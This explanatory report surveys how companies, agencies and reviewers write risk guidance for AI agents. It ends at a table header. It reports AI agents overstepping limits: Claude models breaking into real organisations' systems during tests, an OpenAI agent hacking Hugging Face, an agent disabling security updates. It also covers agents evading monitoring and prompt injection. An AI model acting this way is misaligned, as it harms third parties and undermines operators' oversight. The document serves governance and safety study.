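# How risk-management guidance for AI agents is produced, and by whom

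## What AI agents are and who issues guidance on their risks

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal. While a chatbot writes an answer for the user to act on, an agent can send the email, change the customer record or make the payment itself. By February 2026, agents could work alone for hours, writing and debugging code, managing inboxes and shopping, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is one of many bodies that now publish risk-management guidance for agents, which covers how organisations should identify, assess, reduce and monitor the risks.

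Five kinds of organization issue guidance on the risks of AI agents. Companies write rules for the agents they build or use. Government agencies without enforcement powers, such as NIST, publish advice. Regulators also publish advice, and can enforce some of their texts. At standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), delegates negotiate a text until they agree. Groups of experts publish under their own names or at a government's request. The type of publisher is a poor guide to a text's legal force. For example, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecoms and media, but its framework for agents is voluntary.

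### The parts of an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges at the start, but issuers of guidance describe much the same parts. Take an assistant that arranges meetings for an office worker. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, interprets the request and selects the next step. The instructions are standing rules in plain language, such as never to book anything before nine. The memory holds information from earlier sessions, perhaps that one client prefers mornings. In planning, the model breaks the request into a sequence: look at both calendars, find a gap, send an invitation. The tools are the software the assistant uses to carry out the plan, here a calendar and an email account. IMDA adds protocols, the common formats in which agents exchange messages with tools and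 with one another. Since version 1.5 of the framework, IMDA has also counted the safety controls and the activity log as parts of the agent.

The definition of an agent determines which systems a piece of guidance covers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, emphasises independence. It describes an agent as pursuing objectives that nobody has fully specified, making long-term plans and running without continuous human intervention. The definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, also includes an agent's components, which are at least one generative model and software that gives it tools and some discretion over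 their use. A program that follows fixed rules and contains no language model is an agent in an older sense of the word, and IMDA mentions such programs only to exclude them.

The American definition refers to "SI agents" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" for the same technologies. Hindustan Times reprints the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It helps to search for US texts under both terms, since older documents keep their wording and some agencies still used "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

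### What the agent can do, and how far it decides alone

Two agents with identical parts can carry very different risks. IMDA explains this using the World Economic Forum's distinction between an agent's action-space and its autonomy.

An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions attached to them. The meeting assistant might be allowed only to read one person's calendar, or it might also be allowed to edit that calendar, edit everyone's, or email people outside the company. Some agents can use a whole computer and browser, so their action-space is close to that of a person at a keyboard.

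Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to reach the goal. It depends partly on whether the instructions prescribe each step or let the agent choose the steps, and partly on how much a person is involved. At one end of IMDA's scale, a human reviews and approves every action. In the middle, the agent stops for approval only at significant or critical steps. At the other end, the agent finishes the task and people review the record afterwards.

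What an agent can do and how independently it acts can vary separately. One of IMDA's examples is a programming agent that can search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot change anything. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step. An organisation that cannot supervise an agent closely can therefore still limit what it can do by taking away tools.

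IMDA then relates these properties to the usual definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The scope of the agent's actions, its access to sensitive data and the difficulty of undoing a mistake all affect severity. If the meeting assistant books the wrong slot, the mistake takes a minute to fix, but an email sent to a client with the wrong attachment can't be taken back. Autonomy and the complexity of the task affect likelihood. Access to external systems affects both, since the agent can leak data to those systems and pick up hostile instructions from them.

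### The risk-management cycle

Risk management predates AI by decades. In its basic form, an organisation identifies what could go wrong, assesses how likely and serious each possibility is, treats the risks it will not accept (by removing, reducing or transferring them), monitors the results, and then repeats the process.

A case study in IMDA's framework follows the loop quite closely. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its own system for IT support requests with an agent. Before the launch, it scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer's involvement. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer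 must approve before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. A reviewer audits a sample of the fully automated cases every two weeks, and Dayos plans to reconsider some of the excluded tasks as safeguards improve. The company's own account reports $121,000 a year saved in licence fees but gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how well the method worked.

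Two general frameworks set out this cycle for AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. Its central part, which NIST also publishes separately as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), consists of four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities, training and the organisation's tolerance for risk, and runs through everything else.
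- Map establishes the context: what the system is for, who uses it, whom it could affect, and whether to build or deploy it at all.
- Measure covers testing and tracking, before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- Manage is the response, in which the organisation ranks the risks and acts on them.

The map function corresponds roughly to identifying risks, measure to assessing them and manage to treating them. Monitoring has no function of its own and appears in several places. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist, and it lets organisations choose the categories that suit their needs and resources. This flexibility makes the framework usable almost anywhere, but it also means that two companies can both claim to follow it and still manage risk in very different ways.

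ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, published the other framework, ISO/IEC 23894, in 2023. It adapts ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, to AI and keeps its sequence: set the context and criteria, identify, analyse and evaluate the risks, treat them, then monitor and review, while consulting those concerned and keeping records throughout. It contains guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor can't certify a company against it. The two frameworks are compatible enough to use together. NIST publishes "crosswalks" that match its AI RMF with other frameworks, and Mindgard, a security vendor, lists ISO/IEC 23894 among the standards to which the AI RMF has been mapped.

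Guidance on agents often takes this common method from other frameworks. NIST, NSA and CISA map their practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a separate document about protecting computer systems, and IMDA extends a governance framework that Singapore issued in 2020. Both follow the same cycle, though not necessarily in the same terms.

### Why guidance for chatbots left gaps

NIST responded to the spread of chatbots with its Generative AI Profile, published on 26 July 2024. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) web page, the profile helps identify risks unique to generative AI. Generative AI produces text, images, audio and video, generally for a person to use or act on. That person can catch bad advice before following it, though not reliably. Agents lack this check unless their designers build it in, which is hard to do. IMDA considers continuous human oversight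 of every agent impractical at scale, and warns that people who approve a stream of requests start to approve them without proper review.

Existing rules for controlling staff and software are not enough either. ASD's ACSC and its partners observe that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and they give a plausible hypothetical example. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. It checks these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all the agent's privileges, rewrites contracts and approves payments. In the logs, this looks like normal activity by a trusted agent, so nobody notices for some time. A filter for offensive or false text, the typical chatbot safeguard,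 would not have helped at any stage.

Incident response has similar problems. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. They described monitoring tools that can miss unauthorised agent actions, and agents connected to so many services that isolating one machine may not stop them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened, since the same system can behave differently under similar conditions. NIST's report on the workshop, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, concludes that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST in March, described best practices and even common terminology for monitoring deployed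 AI systems as nascent.

IMDA considers the underlying risks familiar, a mixture of ordinary software flaws and the known weaknesses of language models, which agents express in new ways. The Australian-led guidance likewise recommends that organisations handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. That seems right for the purchasing case, since excessive permissions are an old problem. It is less convincing where there is no attacker, because guidance that assumes an adversary has no obvious place for such cases. In one example from ASD's ACSC, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. NIST, NSA and CISA had to coin a term for the more serious events of this sort, "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. They exclude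 actions that an outsider induced by slipping instructions to the agent. They explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

### The kinds of document

The texts that try to close these gaps differ a good deal in what they commit anyone to.

A company policy, such as the Dayos tiers, binds the company's own staff, but it binds customers or suppliers only through contracts. Voluntary government guidance, such as the AI RMF, binds nobody, though contracts, insurers or courts may come to rely on it. A profile adapts a general framework to one technology or sector and is normally as binding as that framework. The Generative AI Profile is one example, and *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined another for critical infrastructure.

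A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. Signing the EU's July 2025 code for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet certain duties under the EU's AI Act. A standard is a text that a recognised standards body has adopted under its own consensus rules. Most standards are also voluntary. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested. Once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Binding rules are statutes and regulations, such as the AI Act, with penalties for breaking them.

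Recent texts specifically about agents are mostly voluntary. IMDA refers its readers to three from 2025: a report by the World Economic Forum, a draft by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, and a catalogue of threats from OWASP, an open community of software security specialists. NIST added two more in autumn 2026. One is a set of ten principles for giving agents identities and permissions, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. The other is a draft classification of attacks on agents, which NIST (2026) announced in a bulletin.

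| Text | Issuer | Date | Legal force | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* | OWASP | 2025 | None | Security staff who model attacks on agents |
| *AI Agents in Action* | World Economic Forum | 2025 | None | Organisations that evaluate and govern agents |
| *Draft Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | 2025 | None; consultation draft | Organisations that secure agent systems |
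| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies | May 2026 | Voluntary | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |
| *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, version 1.5 | IMDA | 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents, their own or a supplier's |
| *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Voluntary | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents |
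| *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* | NIST, with a co-author from the research organisation MITRE | 27 October 2026 | Voluntary | Agencies and companies that deploy agents; standards bodies |
| *Adversarial Machine Learning*, SP 2400-102e2026 | NIST | 9 November 2026 | Voluntary; draft open for comment until 18 December | Those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems |

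### The steps that every route shares

These issuers differ, but each has to go through the same seven steps: get a mandate, assemble people, gather evidence, write a draft, consult on it, adopt the guidance and later revise it. NIST's AI RMF is a convenient example because NIST went through these steps in public.

A mandate is the authority, or at least the reason, to write guidance. Congress gave NIST its mandate for the *AI Risk Management Framework* in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to the framework's overview page, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. NIST gathered evidence through three workshops and a request for information, which is a public call for written submissions before drafting begins. It then produced a concept paper and two drafts, and consulted the public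 on all three. An issuer adopts a text by making it official, which NIST did by publishing version 1.0 in January 2023.

Other issuers carry out these steps differently. At a company, the mandate may come from a manager's decision, while a standards body adopts its documents by ballot. Consultation can be narrow. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions feedback on the October practices from members of one task group in a NIST consortium. Consultation can also come after publication, as when IMDA issued a first version of its framework and then revised it using comments from more than 60 companies.

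Revision is the most pressing step for guidance on agents, because the technology can make a document outdated within months. Guidance is also revised for reasons other than new knowledge. NIST is now revising the AI RMF, and one of its instructions, from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, is to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

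## How a company writes guidance for its own agents

An AI developer can publish guidance on agents without anyone's permission. Its managers can commission the guidance, approve it and change it later, and the staff who write it often work alongside the people who build the product. These documents differ mainly in their intended readers.

Some of the guidance a company writes sets rules for the company itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models' abilities have become. OpenAI has a similar Preparedness Framework, introduced in beta as "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Other guidance advises customers who build agents on the company's models, for example on which tools to connect and which permissions to grant. Developers also publish reports on the risks of their own models, such as the safety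 report that accompanies a new model.

These kinds of documents are easy to confuse. A risk report may contain a lot of evidence without setting requirements for customers, and a customer guide need not describe how the company runs its own agents. Some documents cover both the company's own practices and guidance for others. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, lists principles that the company aims to follow and offers them to others as guidance they can adapt.

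### From trigger to publication

Companies routinely write guidance when they launch a product. OpenAI publishes a safety report with each major launch. Anthropic also follows a schedule. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, provides for a risk report every three to six months, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

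Test results can force a company to act between launches. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model. Internal evaluations had put the model's cybersecurity skills at "critical", the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Companies write new rules fastest after incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside evaluation partner had left them connected by mistake. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic had tightened its rules by 31 August. A monitoring program now looks for attempts to escape the test environment or reach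 the internet, blocks the action before it runs, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to check the isolation before they start, to state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and to watch the model's reasoning and network traffic live. OpenAI had a similar incident in July, when an agent under test hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI slowed model development in August while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to a later issue of *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

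Staff specialists usually draft the guidance. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team writes the Usage Policy, the rules that customers accept when they use Claude. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team with experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Researchers write the risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names all four drafters and two colleagues who reviewed the text internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which concerns whether Claude itself can be trusted.

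It is harder to see from outside who signs off. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, currently the co-founder Sam McCandlish. Mowshowitz reports that for big advances in capability, version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy gives veto points to senior executives including the chief executive, to the board, and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The 2025 framework for agents doesn't name anyone who approved it.

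The company then decides how much of the text to publish. Anthropic writes an internal version of each risk report and removes some passages before release. It can also change its rules between reports. The August 2026 report opens with a list of changes to the RSP since the previous report, including new thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons. Readers can use the list to compare the old and new thresholds, though they had no say in them.

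### What four developers disclose about their guidance

OpenAI's paper on agents is now mainly of historical interest. In December 2023, when few agents worked well enough to be useful, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed seven practices:

- check that an agent is suitable for the task
- limit its actions, and require approval for some of them
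- give it sensible default behaviour
- make its reasoning readable
- monitor it automatically
- make its actions traceable to someone responsible
- keep the ability to switch it off

The paper names all 16 authors and identifies three as leads. They offered the practices as building blocks for an agreed baseline and listed questions to answer before the practices could be codified. This was a fair way to present advice that had little evidence behind it. OpenAI also offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on those questions, in a programme that has since closed. Its later safety reports include test results, which the paper lacked, but they cover particular models and don't give general advice to people building agents.

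Anthropic's 2025 framework has five principles: keep humans in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with what people want, protect privacy and secure its interactions with other systems. It names no authors and mentions no outside review. Its evidence is mostly product examples. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read files in its working directory without asking but needs approval before it changes code, unless the user has granted lasting permission. Anthropic also refers to its own tests of extreme scenarios, in which models acted against users' wishes, but gives no figures. It acknowledges that reliable measures of an agent's values are hard to build.

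Anthropic promised to revise the framework, and in April 2026 it published a follow-up, *Trustworthy agents in practice*. The follow-up keeps the five principles and adds some lessons from experience. Users had started to tune out repeated requests for approval, so Claude Code gained a mode in which they approve a whole plan before work begins. In usage data, Claude stops to check with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This suggests that Claude notices difficulty, but it doesn't establish that Claude stops at the right moments. Anthropic also says that developers use their own methods to test their agents' resistance to hostile instructions, and that nobody independently verifies the results.

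In 2025, three Google employees, Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive, published a short paper on the company's approach to secure agents. They ask that every agent have a clearly identified human controller, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. Their method combines fixed rules, which ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output, with defences that depend on the model's judgement. The paper explains the design and the reasons for it, so it is more useful to engineers than to readers looking for data on how often the defences fail.

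Microsoft disclosed more about its method. In April 2025 its AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a catalogue of the ways agents fail. The team drew on its own attacks, consulted other Microsoft departments and interviewed practitioners outside the company. The interviews brought in outside experience, but they don't amount to an outside review of the finished text. Microsoft's everyday advice to customers on governing agents is in its online product documentation, which it edits continuously, so a dated copy is useful to anyone who relies on those pages.

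### Disclosure across the industry

These four developers are among the more forthcoming. A wider sample appears in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents by researchers from universities including Cambridge, Washington, Harvard and MIT. It covers chat agents, browser agents (which operate websites for the user) and enterprise agents (which companies configure for their own work).

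The researchers recorded each agent's origins, design, capabilities and safety features from public information and correspondence with developers. They used a language model to flag possible errors, then reviewed each one by hand. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% of developers had responded by publication, and they made substantive comments on four of the 30 entries, according to the AI Agent Index website.

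Of the 30 agents, 24 were new or had major updates to their agent features in 2024 or 2025. The index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Browser agents reached levels 4 and 5. Enterprise agents were at level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing them but at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, so a buyer who judges one by the design screen will underestimate its autonomy.

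Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in the index, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

The index measures what companies disclose, so a blank entry doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. With so few replies, some entries may also be blank because the researchers missed documents. But a customer choosing an agent has much the same public information as the researchers did, and for most agents it includes no safety results. The sample also stops at the end of 2025, and these products change every few months.

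### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When a company publishes a risk assessment, an outside reviewer can check whether the evidence supports it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic several times. Its October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer or user didn't intend.

Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. In the misalignment section, Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It considers severe hidden misalignment across all situations very unlikely, based on finding none in earlier models, on experiments in which it deliberately tried to produce severely misaligned models, and on tests of the current ones. If a model misbehaves only in certain situations,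 Anthropic thinks monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe. A cybersecurity blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the overall rating was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. METR had received more information for earlier reviews. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its March 2026 review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen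 questions.

Anthropic could have redacted any part of the October review or vetoed it, but did neither. METR made small changes, mostly to wording, after the company commented, and says that none of its conclusions changed.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These reservations matter more than the agreement on the rating, because a rating that depends on limited capability no longer holds once there is a stronger model.

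The public version of the report left out examples that had influenced the reviewers, who judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too favourable a view of one of the main safeguards and no way to correct it. The reviewers disclose this problem in their review but can't show readers the examples.

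In November METR published an assessment for which the reviewers had much better access than in October, but the public could check much less of what they found. Four researchers had spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data and staff interviews. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR described in general terms what was missing. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

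### The case for company guidance

The best argument for companies writing their own guidance is that they know things about their agents that nobody else, including agencies and standards committees, can find out from outside. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after the July disclosures, the company searched about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

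However, a company can miss problems in its own records. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed some tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap only while assembling material for METR, and a fourth break-in turned up. The outside review helped before it started because staff had to organize the records for it.

The other advantage is speed. Anthropic introduced new testing rules a month after disclosure, while NIST's AI RMF took 18 months. Even a month is a long time when the flaw is in a product already in use, and guidance that takes 18 months comes too late to help. The comparison is slightly unfair to NIST, since a rule for one firm's test environments needs far less agreement than a framework for every sector.

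Companies can also be franker than the critics expect. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it has a section on agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* is generally severe, but it credits the company with revealing alarming information that it didn't have to. Some disclosure is now required by law. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before selling shares to the public, and US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings. In its filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

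### The case against, and the replies

An obvious objection is that the company assesses its own work, and the people writing the guidance feel the pressure. David Robinson, a contributing author of OpenAI's 2023 paper who went on to lead the writing of its safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay that Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that new rules won't fix this unless the culture changes too. If that's right, a badly run process can produce a well-written report, and readers have little chance of detecting the problem.

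Developers reply that they give outsiders access. Anthropic has promised six METR staff nearly the same access as an employee. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI similar questions about agents inside the companies, which makes it harder for any one of them to choose a flattering test. But companies grant this access at their own discretion, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, though developers let it use their models for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

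METR's record is somewhat reassuring. Its reviewers were openly critical in October, and in a May 2026 review they had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic was expected to revise that report in response. But the October terms gave the company a veto. Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer who wants to be invited back, and outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

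In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions in November made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up too. That is a serious reason to withhold evidence about how to build models faster, but a much weaker reason to withhold evidence about monitoring failures, which other companies would need in order to avoid the same failures.

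In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says that most company claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks it is too early for auditors, and that companies and investigators should first publish far more concrete evidence, in enough detail that a competitor could copy a safeguard and see whether it works. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

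The last objection is that a company can rewrite its rules whenever they become inconvenient. Version 3 of the RSP dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz considers this a broken promise that people had relied on, and calls the new text a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of complaints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary flexibility. Amodei also listed costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as withholding its Mythos models from general release for several months.

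Both have a point, but about different kinds of revision. When a test no longer measures anything, the company should change it without waiting for a committee. But a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it even when stopping becomes expensive. Outsiders who need such a promise have to get it into a contract or a law.

### Signs of a weak company text

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a company's guidance can check for the following weaknesses in the document itself:

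- There is no date, version history or named person responsible, so nobody can tell what has changed or whom to ask.
- The key sentences rely on words such as "appropriate" and "aim to", with no test that an outsider could apply. A rule that an agent needs approval before it modifies files is easy to check. A promise of appropriate privacy protection is not.
- The product's abilities are described at length but the safety section has no results, or it gives a success rate without the number of attempts and the kinds of failure.
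- The tests covered the underlying model alone, although the customer is buying an agent with tools and permissions.
- The text covers only products on sale. The company's internal agents may have wider access than any customer's.
- An outside review is mentioned without its terms: what the reviewers saw, whether the company could veto or redact their findings, and whether it did.
- Redacted passages are missing without any description of what they contained or whether the conclusions depend on them.
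- No result is named that would make the company delay a release, or the threshold moved just as a new model was approaching it.

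## How a government agency drafts voluntary guidance

NIST cannot require organisations to follow its guidance on AI agents, as a company can with its own staff, so the guidance is useful only if they choose to follow it. They are more likely to do so if it deals with problems they recognise, which is one reason agencies ask outsiders for comments. Agencies also need information about AI agents' failures, much of which only the companies have.

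Agencies differ in when they seek input and from whom. NIST asked the general public questions before it wrote its tenets on agent identity. NIST, NSA and CISA took feedback from members of a consortium for their practices on incidents during training and evaluation. Singapore's IMDA published a complete framework, then revised it after companies commented.

| | NIST's identity tenets | Incident practices of NIST, NSA and CISA | IMDA's framework |
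|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A project idea at NIST's cybersecurity centre | The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 | Singapore's AI governance framework of 2020 |
| First public step | Concept paper with questions, 5 February 2026 | Workshop, 14 May 2026 | Version 1.0, January 2026 |
| Outside comments | Over 600 responses to an open call | Members of one consortium task group | More than 60 companies |
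| Resulting text | Ten tenets, 27 October 2026 | Ten practices, 16 October 2026 | Version 1.5, 20 May 2026 |
| Time between the two | Almost nine months | Five months | About four months |

### NIST's request for information

In January 2026 NIST's AI centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), issued a request for information (RFI) on securing AI agents. The centre has since changed its name to CAISSI, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". Anyone could respond to the RFI, and the government keeps the responses in a public online file called a docket.

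CAISI asked about threats to agents, how to secure them and assess their security, limits on the environments where they run, and the need for research and cooperation. It also asked whether NIST's existing frameworks needed additions for agents. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive comments. The docket probably contains several hundred documents, since Amazon's filing is number 532, but the number of substantive comments is more useful for judging a consultation.

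The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations wanted additions for agents rather than a separate regime. Many respondents considered hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads to be the most serious threat. Companies such as Perplexity and CrowdStrike argued that a model's own refusals weren't enough and that at least one fixed check had to sit outside the model. Others asked for shared resources, including tests designed for agents and a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Researchers from Princeton wanted ways to evaluate reliability, since critical infrastructure needs systems that work at least 99.9% of the time and today's agents fall short.

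Most of the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam list come from companies and their trade associations, but a few come from university groups and one from a US state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. Many of the companies sell what they recommend. Okta, which sells identity management, asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domains. An agency has to notice when a company recommends something it sells, though the advice may still be sound, since identity vendors understand the problem better than most.

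Wallsten and Oh Lam think it is hard for any one firm to capture the process, because model developers, cloud providers and security vendors want different things. They worry more that once NIST picks a design for agent identity, every other firm would have to build for it, giving the firm that proposed it a lasting advantage. They add that voluntary status offers little protection, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt NIST's texts as a benchmark. Only one respondent, the App Association (ACT), directly raised the effect on competition, warning that guidance written with the largest computing companies in mind could shut out small developers.

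The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that perimeter defences don't stop an agent that already has permission to be inside. Better passwords and permissions wouldn't solve the problem either, because the agent can gather data, credentials and influence through a series of steps that each comply with the rules. The institute argued that an agent able to navigate a complicated organisation could, in principle, also work out how the organisation monitors it and avoid setting off an alert.

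Wallsten and Oh Lam don't list the institute's response, so someone who read only their digest would miss the institute's argument. Agencies face the same problem on a larger scale, because whoever condenses several hundred documents for the drafters decides which arguments the drafters see.

### From a concept paper to ten tenets

NIST ran a second consultation at almost the same time. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for reproducing those systems. The centre wanted to show how an organisation could identify its agents and control what they can access. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined the project, and the public had eight weeks, from 5 February to 2 April, to respond.

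The paper begins with two pages of questions. Some are basic, such as what organisations use agents for and which risks worry them. Others are technical. Should an agent's identity be permanent or last only for a task? How can an organisation give an agent the least access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what it will need? If an agent combines data from several sources, how does the organisation decide whether the user may see the result?

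Booth and colleagues limited their proposal to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation can see and control them. They excluded agents from untrusted outside sources and left public-facing and personal agents for a possible later stage.

The call drew over 600 formal responses "from across industry", according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. On 27 August NIST published its first discussion of the subject, *Back to the Future*, a blog post about bad security habits that agents make worse, such as sharing passwords. Its topics came from the comments and from other contact with people in the field. The ten tenets followed on 27 October, when Booth (2026) and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on the same blog.

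A comparison of the three texts gives some idea of what changed:

| Subject | February concept paper | August post and October tenets |
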